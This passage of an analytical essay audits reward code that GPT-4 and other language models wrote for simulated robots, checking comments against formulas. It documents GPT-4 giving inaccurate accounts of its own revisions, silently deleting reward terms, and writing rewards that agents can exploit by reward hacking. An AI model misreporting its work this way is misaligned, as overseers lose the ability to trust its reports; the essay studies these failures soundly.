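| −0.5 | 120° | −0.5 | 1.28 |
| −1 | 0° | −1 | 1.65 |

An object half a turn away from the target gets the same reward as a perfect match at $x = 1$, and less than a perfect match at $x = -1$. The name and the comment suggest a distance, so a reader would instead expect the reward to fall steadily as the object turns away from the target.

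The term can still guide the hand to the target. The reward is lowest at $x = 0.5$ and rises towards both $x = 1$ and $x = -1$, which both represent the target orientation. If the hand keeps turning the object in whichever direction raises the term, it will reach the target, provided that the simulator lets the quaternion change smoothly as the object turns. It may take the longer route. An object at $x = 0.2$ is 157 degrees from the target by the shorter route, but the term rises only along the other route, which is 203 degrees. The reason given in the comment doesn't explain this behavior, which depends on each orientation having two quaternions. The comment's range of 0 to 1 excludes the negative values that make it work.

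The hand's training may have included a reward that the printed code does not show. *Text2Touch* (Field, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which describes a system for a real robot hand built on Eureka, reports that Eureka originally added a fixed bonus for success to the reward that the model wrote. When the hand reaches one target, the environment sets another, usually some way off. On the orientation term alone, a hand with $x$ close to $-1$ would earn more by holding the object just outside the success tolerance, for nearly 1.65 at every step, than by succeeding and starting again at a lower reward. A large enough bonus removes that incentive. The hand's successes may therefore be due in large part to a bonus that GPT-4's comments never mention.

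### Fingertips that gain by staying away

The same function contains a term for keeping the fingers near the object. A comment reads "Apply a threshold for the distance", and the code sets $c = 1$ for each fingertip within 0.1 metres of the object's centre and $c = 0$ for the others. `distance_reward` is the average of $e^{-10dc}$ over the five fingertips, where $d$ is each fingertip's distance from the centre.

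For a fingertip 0.05 metres away this gives 0.61, and just inside the threshold it gives 0.37. Beyond the threshold, $c$ is 0, so the exponent is 0 and the result is 1, the highest possible value. GPT-4 probably meant to write $c\,e^{-10d}$, with $c$ outside the exponential, which would give 0 for a distant fingertip. The comment is correct that the code applies a threshold, but the effect is the opposite of what a reader would assume.

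The function also subtracts 0.5 if any fingertip is beyond the threshold. GPT-4's comment, that this is a penalty for not being close enough to the object, is accurate. But the size of the penalty is the same for one distant fingertip as for five. The total reward is the orientation reward multiplied by the average fingertip value, minus the penalty. If every fingertip inside the threshold is 0.05 metres away, it comes to:

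| Fingertips within the threshold | Total when the orientation reward is 1 | Total when the orientation reward is 1.65 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.19 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 0.26 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 0.34 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 0.42 | 1.02 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.15 |

The reward falls by about 0.4 when the first fingertip moves away, then rises with each further fingertip that does, so moving all five away gives a higher reward than keeping four close. When the object is on target with the sign that gives the higher reward, moving all five away even gives more reward than keeping all five at 0.05 metres. Closer fingertips would reverse that last result only within about 0.036 metres of the object's centre, and the object itself may be in the way.

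### A new principle or a coding error?

This function scored 1.45 on the human-normalised scale, where the human experts' reward scores 1. Its values correlated weakly and negatively (−0.26) with those of the human reward. Ma and colleagues present it as one of a few cases showing that Eureka "can discover novel reward design principles that may run counter to human intuition".

They do not say what the principle is. The code suggests instead that GPT-4 made two mistakes and the hand learned well anyway. One line does not produce the range stated in its comment. In the other, the marker for nearby fingers seems to be on the wrong side of an exponential. Nothing in the comments suggests that GPT-4 was deliberately exploiting the two signs of a quaternion or keeping the fingers away. This is not proof, because comments may not reflect the model's reasons, but mistakes explain both lines more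 simply than a discovery does.

The good performance is probably real. Ma and colleagues trained with each final reward five times and averaged the results. If this function was a final reward, as its normalised score suggests, then 1.45 is much better supported than the single-run rise to 10.43. Anyone who treats the function as an error has to explain why the hand learned so well. The two routes to the target and the success bonus are plausible explanations, but nobody has tested them.

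The negative correlation doesn't show which reading is right, since a bug and an original idea can both make a reward differ from the human one. It also isn't clear that the quaternion term caused the correlation. The term gives 1.00 to an object that reaches the target at $x = 1$ and 1.16 to an object 145 degrees away on the negative side. It would have tended to correlate negatively with the human reward if most successes happened on the positive side, and positively if most happened on the negative side. The paper doesn't report which was more common.

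Ma and colleagues print one other reward that correlates negatively with the human reward, at −0.30. It trains a robot arm to open a cabinet drawer and scored 11.98 on the human-normalised scale. Its comments are mostly plain headings, and they match the formulas. Two terms rise as the gripper and its fingers approach the handle, and a third rises as the drawer opens. The drawer term rises steeply, from 1 when the drawer is closed to about 2,400 at the opening that counts as success, while neither of the other terms can exceed 1. A human engineer might well have avoided such a lopsided reward, so Ma and colleagues' reading is reasonable in this case. A negative correlation with the human reward does not by itself indicate that the comments are wrong.

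One could settle the question for the hand by correcting the two lines to match their comments and names, then training several policies on each version of the function. The errors were harmless if the corrected version did as well as the original, and harmful if it did better. If the original did clearly better, GPT-4 had accidentally written something useful that its comments fail to describe. The comment about the range would be false whatever the result. Ma and colleagues do not report such a comparison.

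### A penalty that reads the wrong entries

A transcript for a running humanoid has a different type of error, where a comment names one quantity and the code reads another. A person watched the simulated robot and reported that it moved by squat-jumping. GPT-4 responded with several new terms, including one labelled "Penalize for jumping (both feet off the ground)". The code for that term counts how many of entries 54 and 55 in the robot's list of observations equal exactly zero.

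According to the observation code that Ma and colleagues print for this robot, entries 54 to 74 hold the forces at its joints, and entries 75 to 86 hold readings from separate force sensors. The term therefore checks whether the first two joints have zero force, which indicates little about the feet. It also adds up the count over all the robots simulated in parallel and subtracts the total from every robot's reward, so a robot that jumps loses the same amount at that step as one that keeps a foot on the ground.

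After this revision, the person reported that the legs were alternating and that the robot moved in a low duck walk. Another change, or chance, is more likely than the penalty to have stopped the jumping, because the term had no good way to detect a jump. But anyone comparing the comment with the behaviour would conclude that the penalty had worked. GPT-4 kept the line and its comment unchanged in all three later versions, and the person's feedback never mentioned either.

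### Reward code from newer models

No published study appears to have compared comments and formulas in this way for reward code written by newer models, so it is unknown whether they make the same errors.

Field and colleagues studied the most similar task, in which a robot hand also had to rotate objects. They collected 2,000 reward functions from five models released in 2024 and early 2025: GPT-4o, o3-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-R1. In simulation, the hand completed 5.26 to 5.48 rotations per attempt with each model's best function, compared with 4.92 with the human-written reward, but the attempts ended sooner, after about 23 to 24 seconds rather than 27. The correlations with the human reward were low but positive, from 0.30 to 0.47.

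Their evidence on interpretability is the size of the code. The best generated functions used 5 to 12 environment variables and 24 to 43 lines, while the human reward used 66 variables and 111 lines. Shorter code is easier to check, but its length doesn't show whether the comments are right. The function with the vanishing penalty has three environment variables and about a dozen lines, so it would do very well on this measure.

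The same experiments show that a reward's performance can depend heavily on the success bonus. When Field and colleagues used Eureka's original prompt and added a fixed bonus afterwards, no model's reward produced even 0.2 rotations per attempt. All five models succeeded once they received a full list of the available variables and could set the size of the bonus and of a failure penalty in their own code. Their task was harder than the simulated Shadow Hand's, so the comparison is loose, but the result is still a reason to check what the bonus contributes before crediting a high score to the terms that a model's comments describe.

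Wang and colleagues print some of the code that Claude Haiku 4.5, a model from late 2025, wrote for their key-and-door puzzles. They found two faults in the first version: a bonus of 0.01 at every step for holding the key, and a penalty late in the attempt that discouraged exploration. After three rounds of feedback from training, the model removed the bonus and replaced the late penalty with one for going 60 steps without movement. Wang and colleagues found these faults in what the code rewards by studying how training went, and they don't report whether the comments described the code correctly.

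Newer models program much better than GPT-4 did in 2023 and may well make fewer mistakes with signs and exponentials. Both papers print reward code, so anyone could begin to check this without running new experiments.

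## Terms whose stated purpose is lost in the total reward

A comment can describe a reward term's formula correctly and still mislead, because the agent receives only the total reward, in which other terms may outweigh or cancel that one. The clearest published case is a posture term that GPT-4 wrote for Eureka's running humanoid.

### Speed against posture

The function adds two exponentials,

$$R = e^{v} + e^{h},$$

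where $v$ is the robot's forward speed in metres per second and $h$ is the height of its torso in metres. GPT-4 labelled the second term a reward for maintaining upright posture. In the training record that Ma and colleagues print, the velocity term rises from 1.05 to 204.21 over ten readings, while the posture term starts at 3.26, ends at 3.27 and hardly moves in between.

At these values, a tiny increase in speed makes up for bad posture. A posture value of 3.27 corresponds to a torso height of about 1.18 metres. If the torso sank to the ground, the posture term would fall to 1, a loss of 2.27. A velocity term of 204.21 corresponds to 5.32 metres per second, and at that speed the robot can recover the 2.27 by running 0.011 metres per second faster.

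The calculation treats an average as if every robot ran at the same speed. The task score, which measures forward velocity, was 3.67 at the last reading, and $e^{3.67}$ is about 39. The average of 204 probably came from robots, or moments, that were much faster. But even at 3.67 metres per second, an extra 0.06 would make up for the loss.

The posture term mattered more at the start, when the robot could barely move, and less as it learned to run. At the first reading it was three times as large as the velocity term, and a robot standing still would have needed to gain 1.18 metres per second to make up for the reward lost by sinking to the ground.

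Height also measures uprightness only indirectly. It rises when the robot jumps and may fall very little when the robot leans forward on straight legs. The simulator's observation code includes a direct measure, `up_proj`, of how closely the torso's up direction matches the vertical, but GPT-4 used height instead.

A simulator rule that ends an attempt after a fall may instead have kept the robot on its feet. The readings imply an average torso height between 1.18 and 1.20 metres throughout training, even at the start, when attempts lasted only about 32 steps. Untrained robots that fell and lay on the ground would have lowered that average, so the simulator probably ended each attempt after a fall. Rofunc, a robot-learning library, has a version of this task whose settings include a termination height.

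If a fall ends the attempt, the robot has a strong reason to stay up even without the posture term. Falling forfeits all later reward, which was about 207 per step by the end of training, and the posture term supplied only 3.27 of that. Early in training, the term supplied about three quarters of the reward per step, so it could have helped the robot learn not to fall. But a constant bonus of 3.27 per step would have had nearly the same effect without measuring posture. Training once without the term and once with a constant in its place would show what the height formula added, but Ma and colleagues don't report either comparison.

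### The revision that was meant to balance them

In the next version, GPT-4 divided speed by 5 and height by 10 before taking the exponentials. It wrote in its comments that it raised both temperatures "to balance the impact" of the two terms. One can test this explanation by working out the speeds and heights implied by the first version's lowest and highest readings and putting them into the new formulas. The results are rough, again because the readings are averages.

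| Term | Range before | Spread before | Range after | Spread after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Velocity | 1.05 to 235.50 | 234.45 | 1.01 to 2.98 | 1.97 |
| Posture | 3.02 to 3.33 | 0.31 | 1.117 to 1.128 | 0.011 |

The revision reduced the ratio of the velocity term's spread to the posture term's from about 760 to about 180, so the claim to have balanced the terms is partly true. If GPT-4 had changed only the velocity temperature, the ratio would have fallen to about 6. But it also raised the posture temperature, which shrank the posture term's spread by a factor of 28, even though that term was already too weak.

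Whether posture became more or less important relative to speed depends on how fast the robot is moving. The next table shows how much extra speed would make up for the torso sinking from 1.18 metres to the ground.

| Forward speed (m/s) | Extra speed needed, first version | Extra speed needed, revised version |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.18 | 0.59 |
| 1.4 | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| 3.67 | 0.06 | 0.29 |
| 5.32 | 0.01 | 0.21 |

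The revision made posture count for more relative to speed above about 1.4 metres per second, and for less below that. It therefore weakened the posture term in the slow early phase, when it had mattered most.

The revision also added a penalty for energy use, $-e^{a/5}$, where $a$ is the overall size of the robot's 21 motor commands. If each command lies between −1 and 1, this penalty can vary by about 1.5. Sinking to the ground now lowers the posture reward by only 0.13, so the energy penalty can easily outweigh the posture term. GPT-4 wrote in a comment beside the penalty that it should be subtracted, but the formula already contains the minus sign and the code correctly adds the result. An engineer who followed the comment and changed the plus to a minus would reward the robot for using more energy.

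The task score rose from 3.79 to 4.37 after the revision. Because the revision made three changes at once and each version was trained only once, it's unclear whether any of them helped, or which. A better posture incentive may have raised the score, but so may the new velocity term. Under the first version, a robot that alternated between 3 and 7 metres per second would average 558 per step from the velocity term, compared with 148 for a steady 5. Under the revised version, the figures are 2.94 and 2.72. The new formula encourages sprinting in bursts far less, which might help a robot keep its balance. GPT-4 doesn't mention this in its explanation.

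Language models may be poor at choosing such numbers. Mo (2026), in *Chain of Uncertain Rewards with Large Language Models for Reinforcement Learning*, compared a language model's adjustments with Bayesian optimisation, a statistical search that uses the results of past trials to pick the next settings. On a set of simulated robot tasks that includes this humanoid, the search converged 35% faster on average. Mo also tuned each reward term separately, using a measure of the behaviour that term targets, and reports scores 12.4% higher than from tuning the whole function at once. Mo gives no variation between runs for either figure, so it's hard to know how reliable they are. Separate tuning alone wouldn't have fixed the posture term. A term can be ideal for controlling height and still have almost no effect on the total when added to a much larger one, so the final weights have to be set with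 all the terms present.

### Two accurate comments that cancel

Terms of similar size can also work against each other. Ma and colleagues present a reward for the PushBlock task as an example of "clean and interpretable" code. One comment describes a reward for pushing the block to the left goal, and another describes one for pushing it to the right goal. Each comment is accurate about its own line, but both lines measure the position of the same object, so moving it from one goal towards the other raises one term and lowers the other.

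Suppose the goals are 0.4 metres apart and the object is halfway between them. Moving it to the left goal adds 0.0238 to the total through the left term and removes 0.0215 through the right term. The net gain is 0.0023, so the right term cancels about 90% of the incentive described in the first comment. When the object is far from both goals, however, bringing it closer to them raises both terms.

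The human-written reward for this task avoids the conflict by measuring one handle against the left target and a different handle against the right target. A reader who checked each of GPT-4's comments against the line of code it describes would find no errors.

### A penalty that replaces the reward

All of these functions add their terms together. Some of GPT-4's code for the humanoid, written in response to a person's feedback, does something different. One passage, under the comment "Penalize for low torso position", checks whether the torso is below 1 metre. If it is, the code throws away everything the robot has earned so far at that step and puts −1 in its place. Most readers would expect a penalty to subtract something. The two operations give quite different results:

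| Reward so far at this step | After subtracting 1 | After replacing with −1 | Change caused by the replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | 3.0 | −1.0 | −5.0 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −1.0 | −1.5 |
| −1.0 | −2.0 | −1.0 | 0 |
| −3.0 | −4.0 | −1.0 | +2.0 |

When the reward so far is above −1, replacing it with −1 lowers it, so the comment is right, and the robot loses more the better it was doing. When the reward so far is below −1, the "penalty" raises it.

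That could happen with this code, because the faulty jumping penalty comes first and subtracts the same count from every robot's reward. If the count is 6 at some step, a robot moving at 1 metre per second with a perfectly upright torso gets 1 for speed and 2 for uprightness, so its reward is −3, ignoring the other terms. The code adds the torso height after the replacement. With its torso at 1.01 metres, the robot keeps the −3 and ends on −1.99. At 0.99 metres, its reward is replaced with −1 and it ends on −0.01, so it gets a higher reward by crouching.

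It is unknown how often the reward fell that low. A robot running at several metres per second would normally have a reward well above −1, so the comment may well have been true for most of training. Writing the penalty this way is still risky, because whether it works depends on the value of every line above it.

Replacing the reward also removes the other incentives. GPT-4's summary of the function includes efficient movement and alternating legs among the behaviours it encourages, but a robot below 1 metre gets no extra reward for either. In the final version, GPT-4 also replaced the reward when the robot turned too fast, and it no longer added the torso height afterwards. A crouching robot therefore gets −1 whether or not it also turns too fast. The reward is the same with the torso at 0.5 metres or 0.99, so rising brings no immediate reward until the robot crosses the 1-metre threshold.

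If the robot falls over, the code again replaces the reward, this time with a number called the death cost, and ends the attempt. Suppose the death cost is also −1. A robot that stays crouched for 100 steps collects −100 before discounting, while one that falls at the first step collects −1. The comment on this code is "Penalize for falling", but a robot that can't get out of its crouch gets a higher total reward by falling.

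### When a bonus makes delay worth more than finishing

A small bonus can also outweigh a large reward if the agent can collect it repeatedly. Wang and colleagues call this reward flooding, and it was one of the two most common faults in the reward functions they audited. In one of their key-and-door puzzles, a generated function added 0.02 for every step forward. The agent learned to walk in circles and solved the puzzle only about 5% of the time.

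The goal in these puzzles is worth at most 1. According to the Farama Foundation, which publishes them, reaching it earns

$$1 - 0.9 \times \frac{\text{steps taken}}{\text{step limit}}.$$

Suppose the limit is 640 steps and a competent agent can finish in 40, earning 0.94. Suppose also that three in every four steps are forward moves, whether the agent is heading for the goal or circling. Without discounting, an agent that finishes gets 1.54 (0.94 plus 0.60 in bonuses), while one that circles until time runs out gets 9.60.

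Discounting narrows the gap but doesn't close it. Wang and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.99. An average bonus of $b$ per step over $N$ steps is then worth

$$b\,\frac{1-0.99^N}{1-0.99},$$

which approaches $100b$ for a long attempt. Any average bonus much above 0.01 per step can therefore be worth more than the goal. The table compares the 0.02 bonus with a single bonus of 0.2 for picking up the key, assuming that both agents pick it up at step 20.

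| Added reward | Finish at step 40 | Wander for all 640 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.64 | 0 |
| 0.2 once, for picking up the key | 0.80 | 0.17 |
| 0.02 for every step forward | 1.13 | 1.50 |

The one-time bonus adds the same amount to both totals, so finishing still earns 0.64 more than wandering. It rewards a useful step towards the goal once, much as potential-based shaping would. With the repeated bonus, wandering earns more than finishing.

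If a model said that the repeated bonus "encourages forward movement", it would be right, because the term rises when the agent moves forward, the term makes a real difference to the total, and the trained agent walks forward a lot. It would be wrong to say that the bonus "encourages progress towards the goal", although a reader could easily take the two descriptions to mean the same thing.

Some cases are closer. Claude Haiku 4.5's reward function, for example, gave the agent 0.01 per step for holding the key until it opened the door, plus one-time bonuses of 0.2 for the key and 0.25 for the door. With the same step limit and discount factor, and counting from when the agent picks up the key at step 20, holding the key for the rest of the attempt without opening the door is worth about 0.99. Finishing is worth about 1.09 if the agent can open the door in 10 steps and reach the goal in 20,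 but only 0.96 if it needs 50 steps to reach the goal, with the door halfway.

This bonus favours delay only for an agent that hasn't yet learned a quick route, the agent it was supposed to help. In a short training run with this function, the agent solved 29% of its attempts. Haiku removed the bonus in the next version, and the agent solved 67%, but that version also rewarded it for reaching new positions, so the improvement can't be attributed to the removal alone.

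By the last revision, that reward for new positions was also gone. The final code still records the farthest the agent has travelled in one direction, before and after the door opens, but increasing this record adds nothing to the reward, and the agent can't see it. The tracking therefore cannot have contributed to the final function's 99% success rate. Wang and colleagues nevertheless list this "progress tracking" among the key improvements and write that it guides exploration.

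## What the model says about training results and its own revisions

After the first round of Eureka, GPT-4 also interprets how training went with the previous reward function and describes what it has changed. A reader can check the description of its changes by comparing the two versions of the code. The interpretation is harder to check because it is a claim about why a robot learned or failed to learn, and the reward reflection contains only part of the evidence.

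### What the averages leave out

The reward reflection lists each term's value, averaged over the robots simulated in parallel, at about ten points in training. The listed maximum also seems to be the highest average rather than the highest value any one robot received. In the Shadow Hand log, the orientation term's maximum is 0.36, but a hand that has just reached its target can receive about 0.99. By the end of training, the hands averaged nearly nine successes in a row. An average of 0.36 could come from hands that were always moderately close to the target, or from hands that were on target a third of the time and far from it otherwise.

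Ma and colleagues argue that the model needs these values because the task score gives no information about why a reward function works. The values do help show, for example, when one term is a thousand times larger than another. But every log comes from a policy trained on all the terms at once. When a speed term and the task score rise together, the log doesn't show whether the robot would have run just as fast without the speed term. Finding out requires a second training run with that term removed.

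The advice that accompanies the log is more confident than the numbers allow. If a term's values are nearly identical throughout, the prompt tells GPT-4, "this means RL is not able to optimize this component as it is written". That is one possible reason for a flat line, but there are others:

| Why the term stays flat | Example | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| Training cannot improve it | A hand throws an object but has no control over how it lands | Rewrite the term |
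| The robot already satisfies it | A robot starts each attempt standing at full height | Leave it alone |
| The formula is saturated | $e^{-20d}$ when $d$ is around half a metre | Change the temperature |
| Something else holds it steady | An energy penalty that balances a reward for speed | Leave it alone |

The saturated case is easy to misread because the log rounds to two decimal places. If a hand's distance falls from 0.5 to 0.4 metres, the term $e^{-20d}$ becomes about seven times larger, but the log shows both values as 0.00.

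The last case is the most dangerous. Suppose a robot speeds up until any further effort would add as much to its energy penalty as to its speed reward. From then on the penalty hardly changes, although without it the robot would drive its motors much harder. The prompt lists discarding the term as one of three remedies when a term's value stays flat, but discarding the energy penalty here would remove the only restraint on the motors.

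GPT-4 applied the rule to the humanoid's posture term and wrote that the term had little impact on learning because its values were nearly identical, but a flat average can't establish that. The Shadow Hand's orientation term was also flat after the first reading, but there GPT-4 ignored the rule and called the term "mostly adequate". This was probably the better interpretation. Each success brings a new target, so the average distance from the target can stay the same while the hand gets much better at reaching it. However, GPT-4 also wrote that the term's minimum, maximum and mean were fairly close together, when they were 0.03, 0.36 and 0.32 in the log.

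Later systems give the model more information. In CARD, Sun and colleagues add samples from individual attempts, which show the value of each reward term and some of the robot's observations at intervals. These samples can distinguish a hand that is always moderately close to its target from one that is sometimes on target. CARD picks the attempts with the highest and lowest total reward, so if the reward function is wrong, the "best" attempt may be one that exploits the error. The samples also record whether each attempt succeeded, so the model may be able to detect this.

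Lee and colleagues argue that reward statistics cannot distinguish between different failures that produce similar numbers, so their system bases its revisions on videos. Videos give the model better evidence about what the robot did, but the model still has to work out which reward term was responsible. A better final policy doesn't prove that it identified the right one. To test this, researchers would have to plant a known fault in a reward function, train on it, and count how often the model identifies the fault.

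### Removing the term values

The best evidence that the log is useful comes from an ablation by Ma and colleagues. Giving GPT-4 only the task score cut the average normalised score by 28.6%, and the drop was largest for robots with many joints and sensors. For this comparison they averaged over repeated searches instead of taking the best one, because an average shows more about how the model's behaviour changed.

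The experiment shows that the term values help the search, but the search could still benefit if GPT-4 misinterpreted them most of the time. Eureka writes 16 revisions and keeps the best. If, hypothetically, each revision had a 10% chance of improving on the last version without the term values and a 20% chance with them, the chance that at least one of the 16 was an improvement would rise from 81% to 97%. The values would be well worth including, even though four out of five revisions that used them would fail to improve on the last version.

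The ablation may also have removed the advice on rescaling terms and the instruction to analyse each one, along with the numbers, because Ma and colleagues report that the shortened feedback contained only the task score. A stricter control would keep the whole prompt but swap the labels on the terms, or paste in values from a different reward function. If the search did equally well with the wrong numbers, GPT-4 could not have been relying on the values reported for each term.

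### A revision that did the opposite

The clearest mismatch between a planned change and the code comes from a task called CatchUnderarm, in which two simulated hands must pass an object from one palm to the other. Ma and colleagues started this search from a human-written reward and printed the best revision after one round. The human reward was

$$R_{\text{old}} = e^{-10d - 0.2r},$$

where $d$ is the object's distance from its goal in metres and $r$ is the angle in radians between its orientation and the goal orientation.

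During training, the average distance fell from 0.41 to 0.21, but the average angle stayed between 2.19 and 2.22 radians. GPT-4 concluded that training was unable to optimise the rotation term, which was almost certainly right. The average angle between two orientations chosen uniformly at random is $\pi/2 + 2/\pi$, or about 2.21 radians, so the object's orientation after training was no better than chance.

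GPT-4 also wrote that the success rate was improving over time, which is wrong. The success rate reached 0.25 and then fell to 0.03 over the next three readings.

It then announced two decisions. It would change the scale of the rotation term to make the reward more sensitive to rotation, and it would keep the distance term as it was. The new code computes

$$R_{\text{new}} = e^{-12.5d - 0.1r}.$$

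The rotation coefficient has halved, and the distance coefficient has gone up by a quarter. The next table shows how much the reward grows when the object moves from its average late-training position or angle to the goal. For distance, the goal is 0.03 metres, which counts as success.

| Change | Old reward grows by a factor of | New reward grows by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| Angle from 2.2 to 0 | 1.55 | 1.25 |
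| Distance from 0.21 to 0.03 | 6.0 | 9.5 |

The description is wrong under any reading of "more sensitive". The new function's absolute sensitivity, the change in reward per radian, is at most 0.68 times the old one's, wherever the object is. GPT-4 may have overlooked that the old reward already had rotation inside an exponential. It presents the exponential and the temperature of 0.1 as additions in its summary, but the old function had the same exponential with a temperature of 0.2.

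Success nevertheless rose from 0.33 to 0.64. The misdescribed change could have helped because the task score ignores orientation and counts a catch as successful if the object ends within 0.03 metres of the goal. If the hands cannot control the object's orientation when it lands, the rotation term mostly adds random variation to the reward. That variation could reduce the reward for a perfectly placed catch by up to 47% in the old function and up to 27% in the new one. GPT-4 may therefore have improved the reward by doing the reverse of what it said. Nobody has tested this, and the revision was the best of up to 16, so chance may account for some of the gain.

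If another round followed, the log would not reveal the mistake. The human-written function, which Ma and colleagues had rearranged to fit Eureka's format, records the raw angle as `rot_reward` and the raw distance as `dist_reward`. Both are distances, so lower values are better, and GPT-4 correctly interpreted the change in `dist_reward` as an improvement. But its new code calculates a properly transformed rotation reward, `rot_rew`, and still records the raw angle as `rot_reward`. The next reflection would list the angle again and would not show whether the rotation term had become stronger or weaker.

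### A largely accurate revision

In the same appendix, GPT-4 revised a human-written reward for pouring from a kettle into a bucket, and most of what it wrote was correct. The old function subtracted the distances between the right hand's fingers and the kettle handle and between the left hand's fingers and the bucket handle. Once both hands were close, it added a pouring term, $0.5 - 2d$, where $d$ is the distance in metres from the kettle's spout to the bucket.

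GPT-4 wrote that the pouring term was small and that success was near zero, and both statements match the log. It also wrote that it would use an exponential to rescale the finger distances to between 0 and 1, and that it would add weights. The revised code does both, using the formula $1 - e^{-0.1x}$ for the distances.

Two of its phrases are less accurate. One is that the pouring term would get "more value when the kettle and bucket are closer". GPT-4 changed the term to $1 - 2d$, which adds 0.5 at every distance. The other is that the weights would "balance" the terms. Before the revision, moving the spout closer to the bucket was worth 2 points per metre, and moving the fingers closer to a handle was worth 1. Afterwards, the spout was worth 10 points per metre and the fingers about 0.29 on the right hand and 0.18 on the left at the distances in the log, so the pouring term went from too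 weak to dominant.

The description also omits what may have been the most useful effect, which is that bringing the second hand close to its handle can now raise the reward where it previously lowered it. The pouring term applies only when the fingers of both hands are close to the handles. Under the old formula, the term was negative if the spout was more than 0.25 metres from the bucket, so at 0.3 metres, bringing the second hand close enough reduced the reward by 0.1. Under the new formula, with its weight of 5, the same movement adds 2. The log hinted at the problem because the pouring term's average was sometimes below zero, but GPT-4 mentioned only that it was small.

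The success rate rose from 0.11 to 0.91, a much larger gain than in CatchUnderarm and one that chance is unlikely to explain. Random variation still had a visible effect. In the run that GPT-4 analysed, the old reward's success rate never exceeded 0.01, so the figure of 0.11 presumably comes from other runs of the same function.

### Five versions of a running reward

In one experiment, Ma and colleagues replaced the log with everyday-language comments from a person who watched the simulated humanoid run. GPT-4 wrote one reward function per round, and the person commented on each result. When 20 students compared videos, a large majority preferred the humanoid trained this way, which ran a little more slowly, to the one trained on Eureka's best automatic reward.

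GPT-4's descriptions of the reward were much less reliable. The code reads the robot's state from a list of 108 numbers, and GPT-4 had to pick the right positions in the list. The observation code that Ma and colleagues print shows what each position holds:

| Comment in the reward code | Positions read | What they hold |
|---|---|---|
| Forward velocity | 1 | Forward velocity |
| Upright torso | 10 | How closely the torso points upwards |
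| Low torso position | 0 | Torso height |
| High angular velocity | 4 to 6 | Turning rates, multiplied by a scale factor |
| Joints at limit | 12 to 31 | Angles of 20 of the 21 joints |
| Alternating leg movements | 12 and 13 | Angles of the first two joints |
| Not using both legs equally | 12 and 13 | Angles of the first two joints |
| Jumping (both feet off the ground) | 54 and 55 | Forces at the first two joints |

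The terms for the torso and for forward speed use the right numbers, but none of the three terms for the legs and feet appears to. The first two joints are very probably in the waist. DeepMind's *humanoid.xml* (2021), a file that defines a closely related robot with the same number of joints, lists three waist joints before any leg joint. The observations that Ma and colleagues print for another simulated humanoid follow the same order. Isaac Gym loads its own version of the file, so this isn't certain. GPT-4 wrote "leg" in its comments, but it could not have learned which joints belonged to the legs from the observation code, which doesn't name them.

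The term for alternating legs adds the absolute difference between the two angles, each scaled from −1 to 1. If the joints are in the waist and have the limits in DeepMind's file, a robot standing straight and still receives about 0.43 at every step for "alternating leg movements". Even if the positions had held the two legs' angles, the term would not have rewarded alternation, because it compares the legs at a single moment. A robot could keep one leg forward and the other back and receive the reward indefinitely.

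GPT-4 had better data available for the jumping penalty. In Rofunc's copy of this environment, positions 75 to 86 hold six readings from a force sensor on each foot. A working penalty would have checked those readings and penalized each robot only for its own jumps, rather than for the total across all robots.

The joint-limit penalty is partly right. It applies only above 0.99, so it penalizes a joint bent fully in one direction but not the other, and it omits the last joint. The human-written reward in Rofunc's copy covers all 21 joints in both directions.

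The alternating-legs term reads the waist, so it could have had little to do with the legs alternating. The person's report after the second version that the legs were "indeed alternating" is therefore weak evidence that the term worked.

### What the fourth version left out

The third version made the robot hop on one foot. GPT-4 then proposed three changes, but the code differs from the third version in five places or fails to differ where it should:

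| What GPT-4 said | What happened in the code |
|---|---|
| Add a penalty for not using both legs equally | It added a penalty, but for something else |
| Increase the reward for an upright torso | The weight stayed at 2 |
| Add a penalty for high angular velocity | It added one, which replaces the reward with −1 |
| Nothing | It deleted the penalty for a low torso |
| Nothing | It deleted the reward for torso height |

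The claim about the upright torso comes from a comment in the third version, where GPT-4 raised the weight from 1 to 2 and wrote "Increase reward for upright torso" beside it. That was accurate, but the fourth version copies both the line and the comment, so the comment now describes a change GPT-4 had already made. Anyone who read only the fourth version would take the comment as support for what GPT-4 said it was doing.

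The penalty for unequal leg use is $|a + b - 1|$, where $a$ and $b$ are the two joint angles. This measures how far their sum is from 1, which has nothing to do with whether they are equal. The code also still contains the reward for alternating legs, $|a - b|$, so the two terms act together:

| $a$ | $b$ | Reward for alternating | Penalty for unequal use | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
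| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| 0.9 | −0.5 | 1.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The first three rows have equal angles and no net reward. The robot gets the highest possible net reward, 1, by holding one joint at its upper limit and the other anywhere in the lower half of its range. If these really were leg joints, the two terms would reward a lopsided, frozen pose, which is close to the hopping that GPT-4's code was meant to prevent.

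GPT-4 also expected the angular-velocity penalty to discourage hopping. The penalty applies when the scaled turning rates add up to more than 1. With the default scale of 0.1 in Rofunc's copy, the turning rates must total more than 10 radians per second, or about one and a half turns per second. A robot can hop a long way without turning that fast.

The person noticed one of the deletions and asked GPT-4 to put the low-torso penalty back. This was the only feedback in the dialogue about the code rather than the robot's behaviour, so the person must have read at least part of what GPT-4 wrote. Reading the summaries would have been enough to notice the deletion, because GPT-4's summary of the third version mentions a penalty for a low torso and a reward for maintaining a certain height, and its summary of the fourth mentions neither. Each summary fairly lists the terms in its own version, but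 a reader has to compare the two to see that anything is missing.

GPT-4 apologised for "the oversight" and restored the penalty, but it didn't restore the height reward or mention that it was missing. The restored line is identical to the one in the third version, so that version, including the height reward a few lines below, was probably still in GPT-4's context. The person had asked for only one thing, but without the height reward, a crouching robot gains nothing by starting to rise in the final version.

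An unreported deletion is harder to catch in Eureka's automatic loop, where no person reads the summaries between rounds. The reward reflection lists only the terms that the current function returns, so a deleted term disappears from the log. Earlier versions also drop out of the prompt, so by the next round the model has no record that the term existed. CARD keeps the whole conversation, so the model could still find the deleted term there. Sun and colleagues expect this history to help the model recognise when a revision has made things worse.

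## How often explanations and reward code disagree

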